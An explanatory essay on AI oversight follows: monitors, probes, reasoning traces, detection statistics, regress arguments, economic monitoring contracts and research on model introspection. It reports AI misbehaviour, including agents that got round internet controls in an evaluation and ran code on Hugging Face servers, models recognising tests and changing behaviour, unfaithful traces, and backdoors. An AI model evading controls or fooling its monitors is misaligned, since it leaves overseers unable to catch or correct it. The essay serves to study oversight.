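# Whether AI self-reports and AI monitors can be trusted without a final layer that nothing checks

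## Monitors, self-reports and the layer nothing checks

People who build or use an AI system need to be able to find out when it has done something they did not want, or is about to. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, calls this ability oversight. The report covers auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it during training and use, and investigating incidents afterwards. AI systems now do a growing part of this work. A model may answer questions about its own workings, or judge its own actions or those of another model. These answers and judgments can be wrong, so they may need to be checked too.

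### One patch, three ways of asking about it

Suppose a software company asks its coding agent to speed up a slow login page. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary code around the model that calls tools for it and takes it through rounds of reasoning, acting and observing. The agent proposes a patch, or change to the company's code. The patch makes the page faster, but it also removes the step that confirms a user has permission to open an account, a change nobody requested.

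Before the patch is merged, the company's software asks the agent whether the change is safe, and the agent answers yes. A second model then reads the patch and the agent's answer, writes a short review and gives the patch a risk score. It writes a thousand reviews a week, and an engineer reads thirty of them.

The company is imaginary, but its set-up is similar to real ones. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) summarises an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI. According to the article, coding agents at the leading developers submit their code with a write-up of what they did and why, and people at Anthropic read roughly thirty of these write-ups a week.

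The company could ask the agent whether anything in it registered, while it was writing the patch, that the permission step was being removed. The answer would be a self-report, a model's statement about its own internal states, dispositions or past behaviour. The company could not tell whether the answer was true by reading the patch, because that depends on what happened inside the model. Asking might still help, because the model might have privileged access, meaning knowledge of itself that an outsider with the same inputs and outputs lacks. But the answer might equally be a confabulation, a plausible description that does not come from the state it describes.

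When a model answers "Is this change safe?" about its own patch, it is self-monitoring. The question is about the patch, and an engineer can check the answer by running the code and trying to open somebody else's account. If the model answered yes and the patch has a security hole, the model may have missed the hole, or it may have represented the hole internally and answered yes anyway. The company can't tell which from the answer, which is one reason to want trustworthy self-reports as well.

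The second model must answer the same question about the patch, but it did not write it. It is a monitor, meaning a model, program or person that reads another system's outputs or internals and judges them. The engineer is a monitor too. The company hopes to gain a second opinion, and how much it gains depends on shared errors, the mistakes two models make on the same cases more often than chance would produce.

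In practice these arrangements overlap, because whoever judges an agent's patch also sees the agent's write-up, which is a self-report. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers argue, in Help Net Security's account, that reviewers who read the agent's explanation, even sharp ones, tend to go along with its stated intent. They also describe a slower version of the problem. As agent-written code and tests accumulate, reviewers come to use them as their standard of what is normal, so an agent's consistent blind spots can end up in the tests that should catch them.

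### The base level, and what "unchecked" can mean

The second model checks the agent's answer about the patch, and the engineer checks the second model's review in thirty cases out of a thousand. In the other 970, the company accepts or rejects the patch on the review alone. For those patches, the second model is the base level, meaning the component whose verdict the company accepts with nothing checking that component while it runs. For the other thirty, the engineer is the base level. The base level is therefore a role that can be filled differently from one patch to the next.

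The word "unchecked" covers at least three different complaints about the final layer, so calling the layer unchecked isn't enough reason to conclude that nobody should trust it.

One sense of "nothing checks" is that nothing monitors the component while it runs. A hallway smoke detector, for example, has no second device to confirm its readings. The same was true of some OpenAI agents in July 2026. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, describes how agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation and ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in those evaluations. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitors on, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30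 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. The replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and no independent validation of it has been published.

Another complaint is that nobody tested the component before relying on it. That isn't true of the smoke detector, whose maker exposed the design to smoke before selling it. The answer is less clear for AI monitors, because a test can go out of date. Help Net Security notes that when a developer swaps in a new model, the monitor keeps grading it by the old model's behaviour until someone updates the rules. A monitor that tested well in spring may therefore be close to untested by autumn. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also concedes that no one can test a model in every possible environment, so developers rely on proxies. In one study, the company found that certain models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable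 test cases, but that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore a reasonable guide to which models behaved better, but less reliable for predicting how often they would misbehave.

The third complaint, that people trust the component without any reason to, is the serious one. Test results, a long record of use and an understanding of the mechanism are all reasons to trust a component. Engineers know, for example, why smoke that scatters light onto a smoke detector's sensor sets off the alarm, and roughly what would stop it from doing so. The detector is unchecked only in the sense that nothing monitors it.

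The company in the example could also set a third model to watch the second and a fourth to watch the third, without testing any of them. Every model but the last would then have a monitor, but the company would have no better grounds for believing any verdict in the chain. The argument that a chain of checks must stop, loop or go on forever is about monitoring at run time, not about whether anyone has tested the stopping point or has grounds to trust it.

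### What a monitor can read

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each word or word fragment that might come next. Other software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the program again. An answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred of these rounds. In computing the probabilities, the model produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A developer can record all of them, but they come without labels for what they represent.

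A probe is an attempt to supply a label. To build one for "this code removes a safeguard", researchers collect texts for which they already know the answer, record the activations while the model processes each text, and fit a small classifier that separates the two groups. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation *aᵢ* by a fixed weight *wᵢ* and adds up the results:

score = *w₁a₁* + *w₂a₂* + … + *b*

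where *b* is a constant. A high score means that the activations resemble those from the texts that had the property. Probes cost very little to run. They also learn only what their examples teach them, and a high score shows that the information is present in the activations, which falls short of showing that the model acted on it. Taylor and colleagues report that developers are starting to use linear probes in some products, while more elaborate methods of reading a model's internals remain too immature for broad safety-critical use.

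Many current models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, on the way to an answer or an action. In the example, the model might write that the permission lookup accounts for most of the delay. A monitor with access to that line can spot the problem much more easily than one with only the patch. Taylor and colleagues rate the reasoning trace as the most informative signal that monitors have at present. They treat action-only monitoring, which ignores the model's reasoning, as a minimum that is adequate where the harmful act is obviously incriminating, which the removal of a permission step in a long patch may not be.

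A trace resembles a self-report, but the model writes it while doing the task and can draw on it in later steps, whereas it gives a self-report in reply to a question about itself. Neither is a complete record. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, points out that the trace does not represent a model's full computation, so it may not be faithful to the underlying reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, UK AISI and elsewhere, recommends more work on reading traces but acknowledges that this method, like all other known oversight methods, misses some misbehaviour.

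### Detection rate, false alarm rate and AUROC

To find out how good the second model is, the company needs patches that someone has established to be bad or harmless without relying on that model. The usual way to get them is to write some bad patches on purpose. Say the company assembles 1,000 patches, 10 bad and 990 harmless, and the second model flags 8 of the bad ones and 99 of the harmless ones. Its detection rate, the share of bad patches it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent. Its false alarm rate, the share of harmless patches it flags, is 99 out of 990, or 10 per cent.

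Those figures sound respectable until someone has to read the flags. There are 107, and only 8 of them point to a bad patch, about one in thirteen. In general, if a share *p* of all patches is bad, the detection rate is *d* and the false alarm rate is *f*, then

share of flags that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When only 1 per cent of patches are bad (*p*), harmless patches outnumber bad ones so heavily that the false alarm rate (*f*) largely determines the result. Cutting *f* from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would leave about 18 flags, 8 of them correct.

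Reading patches at random does far worse. If the engineer draws thirty of the thousand at random, about three times in four the draw will contain no bad patch. The two bad patches that the second model missed are also still in the unflagged pile, with nothing to mark them. The company could sample that pile. Diario TI reports that OpenAI does something similar, sending on a random 5 per cent of the traffic its probes do not flag. Here, 5 per cent would be about 45 patches, with roughly one chance in ten of including either of the two.

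Most monitors give a score, and someone has to choose how high it must be to count as a flag. In a smaller case, three bad patches score 9, 7 and 4, and four harmless ones score 8, 5, 3 and 1.

| Flag every patch that scores | Bad patches flagged | Harmless patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 7 or more | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 4 or more | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |

The monitor is the same in every row, yet it flags few patches in the first and many in the last. Researchers who want a single number for the monitor often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots detection rate against false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. The small example has twelve pairs of one bad patch and one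 harmless patch. The bad patch with a 9 scores higher than all four harmless ones, the 7 higher than three and the 4 higher than two, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. Scores unrelated to whether a patch is bad give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those that would produce more false alarms than the engineer could check. Two monitors with the same AUROC can therefore differ a good deal at the low false alarm rates a company can tolerate.

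### Why the question is practical in 2026

The engineer with thirty reviews fairly illustrates how much more agents produce than people read. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI uses a frontier reasoning model to monitor around 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, with reviews arriving about half an hour later. Both OpenAI and Anthropic review coding sessions after they end, so a company can merge a patch before its risk score arrives. OpenAI has since widened its coverage to most deployment settings for its frontier models, including every internal setting where they use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

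Human reviewers mainly check what automated monitors flag, and there may not be enough of them. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, compare this with cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71 per cent of staff in security operations centres report burnout. Agents are also doing more that needs monitoring. Tools that let an agent act directly, by editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27 per cent of the tools agents use in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026.

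UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of *Loss of Oversight*, judges that existing techniques largely work well on current systems. But Taylor and colleagues argue that these techniques work because of properties that current systems happen to have, such as reasoning in text that people can read and having only a limited ability to tell a test from real use. The report identifies more than twenty ways in which such properties could erode. Some erosion has begun, as models increasingly recognise evaluations and adjust their behaviour, which undercuts the testing that a base level depends on. A move to architectures that reason entirely in activations would remove the readable reasoning altogether.

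These forecasts draw on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and the team's own analysis. The experts disagreed on important points, including whether such architectures will become dominant and whether training a model to be honest in tests makes it honest in use. Taylor adds, as a personal view, that the hardest problems to catch are usually those the model has no introspective awareness of, such as an isolated backdoor (a behaviour that only a hidden trigger sets off). If that is right, asking the model would help least with the problems that are hardest to catch.

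In December 2026, UK AISI published firmer evidence from its own pre-release tests of frontier models. The follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says it is common practice to use a language model as a monitor. It finds that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected in May.

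## Why a chain of checks must stop, loop or go on for ever

The worry that checkers need checking is much older than AI. In a passage of the Roman poet Juvenal's *Satires*, friends tell a husband to lock up and guard his wife. The speaker replies, *quis custodiet ipsos custodes?* (who will guard the guards themselves?), and adds that a careful wife begins with the guards. Modern editors doubt that Juvenal wrote these lines. In a longer version, found in an Oxford manuscript, the guards keep quiet about her affairs in return for her favours. Wieland, in *Proto-Regress Argument Schemas*, uses the passage as an example of a regress argument. The husband wants guards because he doesn't trust his wife, but he can't trust the guards either, and guards for the guards would leave him with the same problem.

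In *AI auditing AI*, Shark raises the question for AI systems that audit other AI systems, and answers that human judgment must remain the final arbiter. But he wants AI auditors because he thinks people can't keep up with the models' speed and complexity. Putting a person at the end settles where the checking stops, but it doesn't show that the person can do the final check.

### The argument and its proof

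Take the company with the login page again. The regress argument needs two premises about it.

1. The company has a finite number of components, counting every model, program and person that could check something.
2. No chain of checkers leads back to its start. If the second model checks the agent and the engineer checks the second model, then the agent doesn't check the engineer. Nothing checks itself, either.

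It follows that at least one component has no checker, and that every chain of checkers ends at a component of that kind.

To prove it, we start with any component, such as the coding agent. If nothing checks it, the proof is done. Otherwise, we move to a component that checks it and repeat the step. Every move leads to a component we haven't visited, because a return would break the second premise. With *n* components we can make at most *n* − 1 moves, so the chain must end, and it can only end at a component that nothing checks.

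For a patch that the engineer reads, *n* is 3 and the chain ends with the engineer after two moves. If the company hires a security lead to check the engineer, the chain ends with the security lead instead. If two engineers read the second model's reviews and nobody checks either engineer, there are two chains, each ending with an engineer.

Anyone who wants every component to have a checker must give up one of the premises. Giving up the first allows an endless chain of checks, and giving up the second allows a circle. The smallest circle is a single component checking itself, as when the company asks the agent whether its own patch is safe.

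A company with a finite staff could run an endless chain of checks by spreading them over time. Someone could review Monday's reviews on Tuesday and Tuesday's on Wednesday, for as long as the company exists. Every review would eventually be reviewed. But on any day, nobody has yet reviewed the newest review, so if the company merges a patch that day, it relies on a verdict that nothing has checked.

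### Three answers from philosophy

Philosophers face the same three options when they ask what justifies a belief. A justified belief needs a reason, which is usually another belief that needs a reason too, so the chain of reasons must stop, loop or go on for ever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* traces this argument back to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus and sets out three replies.

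Foundationalism is the view that some beliefs are justified without support from other justified beliefs, and that these support the rest. A foundationalist design for monitors would have a deliberately chosen base level, supported by something other than another monitor. Plato's *Republic* has an early version of this answer. Socrates proposes to educate the city's guardians properly, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

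Infinitism accepts the endless chain. The usual objection is that such a chain only passes the problem on, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a bag of sugar. Anne borrows the bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. Anne now has sugar, yet nobody in the chain has less than before, so it's a mystery where the sugar came from. Similarly, if each monitor's verdict is credible only because the next monitor approved it, it's a mystery where the credibility came from.

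The philosopher Ricki Bliss replies that such a chain can still explain each member by the next one, even if it can't explain why the chain contains any sugar. An endless chain would be enough if the company wants a record of who approved each verdict, but not if it wants a reason to think that any of the approvals track the safety of patches.

Endless series are also less troubling when they have a first member on which the rest depend. Few people object to the natural numbers, which begin at zero and go on for ever. Likewise, a company could start with a well-tested monitor, use it to help test a second, use the second to help test a third, and never stop. Errors might build up, but the first monitor's credibility would not depend on a test that nobody has run yet.

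Coherentism allows beliefs to support one another in a web. Ernest Sosa compared this structure to a raft and the foundationalist's to a pyramid. A coherentist approach to monitors would compare several verdicts on the same patch and count agreement as evidence. That evidence is weaker when the monitors share errors, because they are then more likely to agree when they are wrong.

### From unmonitored to untrustworthy

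The proof establishes that some component is unmonitored. To conclude that nobody should trust that component, a sceptic needs a further premise, such as that a verdict deserves trust only if another trustworthy component checks it at the time. Given that premise, no verdict deserves trust in any finite arrangement without loops. The unchecked component at the end doesn't deserve trust, so neither does the one below it, and so on down to the agent.

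There is little reason to accept the extra premise, as the smoke detector example showed. If two companies have the same agent, second model and engineer, but only one tested the second model before relying on it, the proof applies equally to both because it doesn't count evidence from before deployment.

The sceptic can fairly ask who checked the test, since its known answers have to come from somewhere. In the example, a programmer might take a working patch, delete the permission step and confirm that she can now open another user's account. She could make a mistake, but a colleague could repeat the attempt. Her evidence that the patch is bad comes from what the software did, so it doesn't depend on the verdict of the monitor she is testing or of another monitor that is just as hard to assess.

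The argument still has some force, because today's patch may differ from every patch in the test, and a run-time monitor would at least read it.

### Owners, circles and bribes

Economists usually assume that a monitor can do the job and ask why it would bother. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked this in a 1972 paper on why firms exist. Suppose two partners split their profits equally, and extra effort by either one costs that partner 6 and adds 10 to the profits. That partner would get only 5 of the gain, so the effort isn't worthwhile for them, even though it would leave the pair 4 better off. The partners could hire a monitor to watch them and pay each according to effort, but a monitor on a fixed wage can slack off too.

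Alchian and Demsetz proposed that the monitor should keep whatever is left after paying everyone else's wages, so slack monitoring would cost the monitor money. This is a foundationalist answer, because the chain of checks stops at an owner whose self-interest is the reason to trust the monitoring.

Rahman (2012) took the title *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* from their paper but disagreed with its answer. If wages depend on the owner's report, the owner has a motive to lie. Once the workers have made their effort, the owner can save on wages by reporting that they slacked. Workers who expect this won't make the effort. The objection assumes that the owner and the workers won't deal with each other again, since otherwise the workers could retaliate later. Even so, it shows a gap in the proposal, because an owner can want the firm to make money without wanting the report to be accurate.

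Leonid Hurwicz considered a circle of monitors in his 2007 Nobel lecture, "But Who Will Guard the Guardians?". *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) describes this circle, in which B monitors A, C monitors how B does that, and A monitors how C does that. Everyone has a monitor, but A's check on C is a new piece of work. If someone must check that too, B has to do it, and C must then check B's new work. The series of checks therefore never ends, and only some of them will be complete at any time. Each person stays honest because they expect the next person to catch and punish a lapse.

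Strulovici objects that the monitors in the circle can collude, because each has some indirect control over his own monitor. C can overlook B's laziness if A overlooks C's, and B can overlook A's in return.

He also models the effect of bribery on an endless chain. An investigator can accuse a suspect, a second can accuse the first of inventing the charge, a third can accuse the second, and so on. Investigating costs money and doesn't always uncover a lie. The investigators care only about money, and any of them can hide a discovery in return for a payment from the person it would expose.

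To rule out these bribes, the reward for exposing a liar must be at least as large as the liar's fine. If the fine is 20 and the reward is 10, the liar will pay up to 20 for silence and the investigator will accept anything above 10. But rewards also tempt investigators to invent accusations, and the fine for doing so must be larger than the reward because they may not be caught. Suppose, for simplicity, that the next investigator always checks, never lies and catches half of all invented accusations. A reward of 10 then requires a fine of at least 20. The next investigator must therefore be offered a reward of at least 20 and face a fine of at least 40. The reward at least doubles with each link, so after ten more links it exceeds 10,000.

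Strulovici proves a more general result. If investigations can miss a lie and rewards have any upper limit, the chain cannot have both honest investigation and freedom from bribery. An investigator who expects the next one to ignore the facts has no reason to work to find the truth, so neither does the investigator before him. The bargain between the wife and her guards is enough to break such a chain, however many guards the husband adds. Strulovici takes this to highlight how much institutions depend on ethical behaviour, which would again mean that the chain rests on something other than another monitor.

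### Rahman's secret request

Rahman's own solution changes what the monitor gets paid for. Rahman's 2010 working version introduces it with Ann, who owns a restaurant, and Bob, who is supposed to compare the till with the bills each night. Only Bob knows whether he has counted the money. If Ann pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can make that report without counting. A fixed wage gives him no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

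So Ann sometimes takes money from the till in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he doesn't. Bob can be sure of his wage only if he counts the money.

Rahman then applies the idea to a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson, whose employer economists would call the principal. The scheme runs as follows:

1. The principal commits to a table of payments.
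2. The principal privately asks Friday to work or, occasionally, to shirk.
3. The principal separately tells Robinson whether to monitor, without revealing what Friday is supposed to do.
4. If Robinson monitors, he sees what Friday does. He then reports that Friday worked or that Friday shirked.
5. The principal compares the report with the secret request and pays accordingly.

Suppose the principal asks Friday to shirk one day in five. On days when Robinson is supposed to monitor, he is paid 2.5 if he reports work and the principal asked for work, 10 if he reports shirking and the principal asked for shirking, and nothing if his report doesn't match the request. Resting saves Robinson the effort of monitoring, which is worth 1 to him.

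| What Robinson does | Principal asked for work (4 days in 5) | Principal asked for shirking (1 day in 5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors and reports the truth | 2.5 | 10 | 4 |
| Rests and reports work | 3.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Rests and reports shirking | 1 | 11 | 3 |

Robinson does best by monitoring and telling the truth. The payments here are twice those in Rahman's table. Under Rahman's payments, Robinson would be indifferent between monitoring and resting.

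Friday also needs a reason to cooperate. Suppose Robinson monitors on half the days, and Friday gets 4 whenever the principal asked him to work and Robinson confirms that he did. Working earns him 2 on average, and shirking would save him only 1 unit of effort, so he works when asked. When the principal asks him to shirk, he has no payment to earn by working, so he shirks.

The principal would like to ask for shirking as rarely as possible, since it wastes a day's work. Let *q* be the share of days with a secret request to shirk, and *b* the payment for reporting it. Compared with resting and always reporting work, honest monitoring gains Robinson *q* × *b* on average and costs him 1, so he monitors willingly only if

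*qb* > 1

If the secret requests come one day in five, *b* must be more than 5, and if they come one day in a hundred, it must be more than 100. Rahman shows that the principal can get arbitrarily close to having Friday always work while Robinson hardly ever monitors, but only with payments that grow without limit. If the principal can't pay more than 50, the requests must come more often than one day in fifty.

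Rahman suggests avoiding the wasted work by asking Friday to do something harmless, such as changing the colour of his socks. This would test whether Robinson was looking. It would be a poorer test of whether Robinson could recognise shirking, though in Rahman's model he always can once he looks.

The principal might also worry that Robinson will find a lazier way of monitoring that no test can catch. Rahman replies that if the lazier method produces the same reports as proper monitoring, equally often, whatever Friday does, then it still exposes Friday's shirking, and nobody needs to prevent it or monitor for it. If it produces different reports in some situation, the principal can ask Friday to create that situation and adjust Robinson's pay. Robinson could then look for a still lazier method, but he has a finite number of options, so the search ends.

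Versions of this contract were in use before Rahman analysed it. For example, the US Transportation Security Administration superimposes pictures of bombs on the screens of airport baggage inspectors. A company that slips its own bad patches into a monitor's workload does something similar.

### What the scheme takes for granted

The principal has to keep to the payment table. A principal who could deny having asked for shirking would save 10 every time Robinson caught it, and Robinson would soon stop looking. Rahman deals with this in his main model by assuming that the requests and reports are verifiable.

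The requests also have to stay secret from the monitor. If Friday tells Robinson what the principal asked for, Robinson can collect his pay without looking, and Friday can shirk on days when he should work. Rahman acknowledges this weakness and gives modified payments that leave Friday with no reason to tell Robinson the truth, but they can't stop Robinson from buying the information. Robinson also can't take over the principal's job of making the requests, because he would then know the right report in advance.

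Robinson's work is checked only because the chain now ends with the principal, whom nobody monitors. Rahman argues that nobody needs to, at least in a version with two workers in which all the payments are between Robinson and the workers. The principal then pays nothing and has nothing to gain by misreporting. This removes one motive for dishonesty, but Strulovici points out that the principal and the worker could still make a corrupt deal.

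### Training in place of payment

For a language model that works as a monitor, the nearest equivalent to a wage is reward during training. The developer's software scores each answer, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A developer can reproduce much of Rahman's scheme by mixing in bad patches written by its own staff, without telling the model which ones they are, and rewarding correct verdicts. If the rare bad patches carry enough weight in the score, a model that calls everything safe will score poorly, just as Robinson does poorly by always reporting work. Raising a score also costs the developer less than raising a wage costs a principal.

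The comparison is weaker once training ends. Robinson monitors today because he expects to be paid for today's report. A model in use may have no reward at stake, and its behaviour depends on what it learned in training. It may have learned to read patches carefully, or to flag some feature that the planted patches share and real ones lack. Robinson has no such shortcut, because Friday really is shirking when he shirks on request, and it looks like any other shirking. Models may well find a shortcut, given UK AISI's finding that they increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated.

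Incentives also can't give a checker an ability it lacks. Rahman's contract gives Robinson a reason to look and to tell the truth, and in Rahman's model that is all he needs. A language model might check every line of a patch, report exactly what it found and still not notice that the permission step is missing. Increasing the reward for correct answers would help only if training could teach it to see the problem.

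Rahman's scheme therefore fits AI monitors best before deployment, when the developer can plant cases whose answers it knows. As the principal, the developer chooses the cases, keeps them secret and decides how many misses are acceptable, and nothing in the scheme checks whether it does this well.

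## Testing self-reports against what a model does

A developer can test a monitor on planted bad patches, but a self-report is harder to test. If the company asks its coding agent whether anything in it registered the loss of the permission step, nobody has a right answer to check the reply against. The reply could also be right by luck, or for a reason that won't apply next time. Researchers have therefore had to define a good self-report before looking for one.

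### What a self-report has to get right

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) uses the term "introspective awareness" only when a model's description of its internal state meets four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true. | A model claims to know something it doesn't know. |
| Grounding | The description depends on the state, so a different state would have produced a different description. | A model calls itself a transformer-based language model because its training taught it to. |
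| Internality | The state influences the description inside the model, and not by way of text the model has already written. | A model reads its own odd replies and concludes that a user has tricked it past its safety training. |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the fact about its state before or while reporting it. | Something pushes a model towards the word "love", and it says that it is thinking about love. |

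Inaccurate self-reports can be hard to spot. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. One of the mechanisms the model used responded to sums near 92. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described steps it hadn't used.

Suppose researchers stimulate the model's activations so that "love" becomes a likely next word, then ask what it is thinking about. "I am thinking about" is a natural way to begin the answer, and the stimulation supplies the last word. The answer is true, it depends on the stimulation, and the influence ran inside the model, but the model didn't recognise its state until it finished the sentence. To avoid this problem, Lindsey asks whether the model notices an unexpected thought. Stimulating "love" doesn't make the model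 more likely to say "yes", so a correct answer takes a further step. Lindsey concedes that this is only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reduce introspection to two conditions. The first is privileged access, which they take to mean that the report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain. The other is second-order computation, which requires the model to represent something about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess". This is close to Lindsey's fourth criterion.

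Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection, because a language model computes everything from its activations. It uses them even to judge whether a film review is favourable, and we wouldn't call that introspection. They also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow unusually large. The rule could be very reliable without monitoring anything as a state of the model.

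The company might be happy with such a rule, as it would be with a smoke detector. But it would be making a mistake if it took the printed sentence as a sign that the model could introspect in general, and began asking the model about other things.

### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for privileged access with a contest between a model and an equally well-informed outsider. One version went as follows:

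1. They ran the model Llama 70B on many short prompts and noted some property of each reply, such as its second character.
2. They fine-tuned Llama (trained it further on examples) to answer questions like "Suppose you were asked the following. What would be the second character of your output?"
3. They fine-tuned another model, GPT-4o, on the same number of questions and answers about the fine-tuned Llama.
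4. They asked both models about Llama's replies to kinds of prompt that had appeared in neither training set. The models had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning.

They then swapped the roles.

| Whose replies | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

The swap matters because GPT-4o was the more capable model, so ability alone could have explained the result if it had predicted both models better. More training didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points when predicting itself.

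Binder and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised facts about themselves. They trained the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 replies written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how it replied to other prompts. None of this training involved questions about itself. Afterwards, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time. If it had been relying on memorised facts, its predictions would have matched its old behaviour more often than its new behaviour.

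A model can still pass without observing any internal state, by what Binder and colleagues call self-simulation. Asked for the second character of its reply to "Near the summits of Mount", the model may work out that it would say "Fuji" and read off the "u". GPT-4o can't do this for Llama, so a model does have a real advantage in predicting its own behavior. But it is only doing what it would have done anyway, plus one small step. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation satisfies privileged access but deny that it satisfies second-order computation.

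Self-simulation would also explain where the models failed. They did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story they would write. A model can't compute a whole review internally before producing its first word.

One of the failed tests was closer to what an overseer wants to know. Binder and colleagues asked Llama to predict whether it would abandon an answer if the user replied "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 50 per cent, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5 per cent accuracy. A company worried about an agent that gives way under pressure would have gained nothing by asking the agent instead of another model.

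### What the outsider may do

How impressive a self-report is depends on what information an outside observer had. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) proposed a "lightweight" definition of introspection that doesn't refer to an outside observer. Under this definition, a model introspects if it describes an internal state accurately and a causal process connects the state to the description.

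Comşa and Shanahan's example was sampling temperature, a setting in the software that picks each next word. At a low temperature, the software nearly always picks one of the most likely words, while at a high one it picks unlikely words more often. The model has no direct access to the setting. They had a model write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. It judged correctly in the examples they published, but they offered these to illustrate the definition and did not measure accuracy.

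In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues think the definition is too broad. Suppose a nurse takes a sleeping patient's temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer. If he then reports a fever, his report is accurate and was caused by his fever, but he learned of the fever from a thermometer that anyone in the room could have read. Song and colleagues therefore count a model's self-report as introspection only if the process behind it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

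They repeated the elephant test in June 2025 with four models from OpenAI and Google. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and asked for a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures), sometimes specifying that it be "factual" or "crazy". All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The models based their reports on the style of the text, which depended mostly on the request.

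In a second experiment, Song and colleagues compared a model's judgement of its own temperature with other models' judgements of the same sentences. The model had no advantage, but none of the models did better than chance, so the experiment found no successful self-reports for the other models to match.

Taken strictly, the cost condition seems to rule out the result of the contest between Llama and GPT-4o, although Song and colleagues cite that result as evidence of privileged self-access. An outsider who is allowed to run Llama can give it the prompt and look at the second character of its response. This takes about as much computation as asking Llama to predict the character, and it gives a better answer. Binder and colleagues themselves acknowledge that one could simply run the model. Whether their result counts therefore depends on whether the outsider may run the model or only study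 records of its behaviour. A developer can usually do both, so a self-report is useful to a developer only when running the model wouldn't settle the question.

### Preferences that nobody could guess

Running a model reveals what it chooses, and it takes many runs to work out why. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, went after the reasons. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between two condos. Every option had five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight *ω* between −100 and +100. A decision-maker chose the option with the higher total:

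score = *ω₁o₁* + *ω₂o₂* + … + *ω₅o₅*

where *o₁* to *o₅* are the option's values on the five attributes. Take just two attributes, and suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 60 and floor area a weight of −30. A condo that rates 0.9 for height and 0.2 for area scores 54 − 6 = 48. One that rates 0.3 and 0.8 scores 18 − 24 = −6, so he takes the small condo with the high ceilings. Common sense is no help in guessing these weights, because a preference for low ceilings was just as likely.

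Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without ever showing them the weights behind those choices. The models then made 50 new choices for each decision-maker, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best explained them. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't look back at their choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The estimated weights served as the known answers for checking these self-reports.

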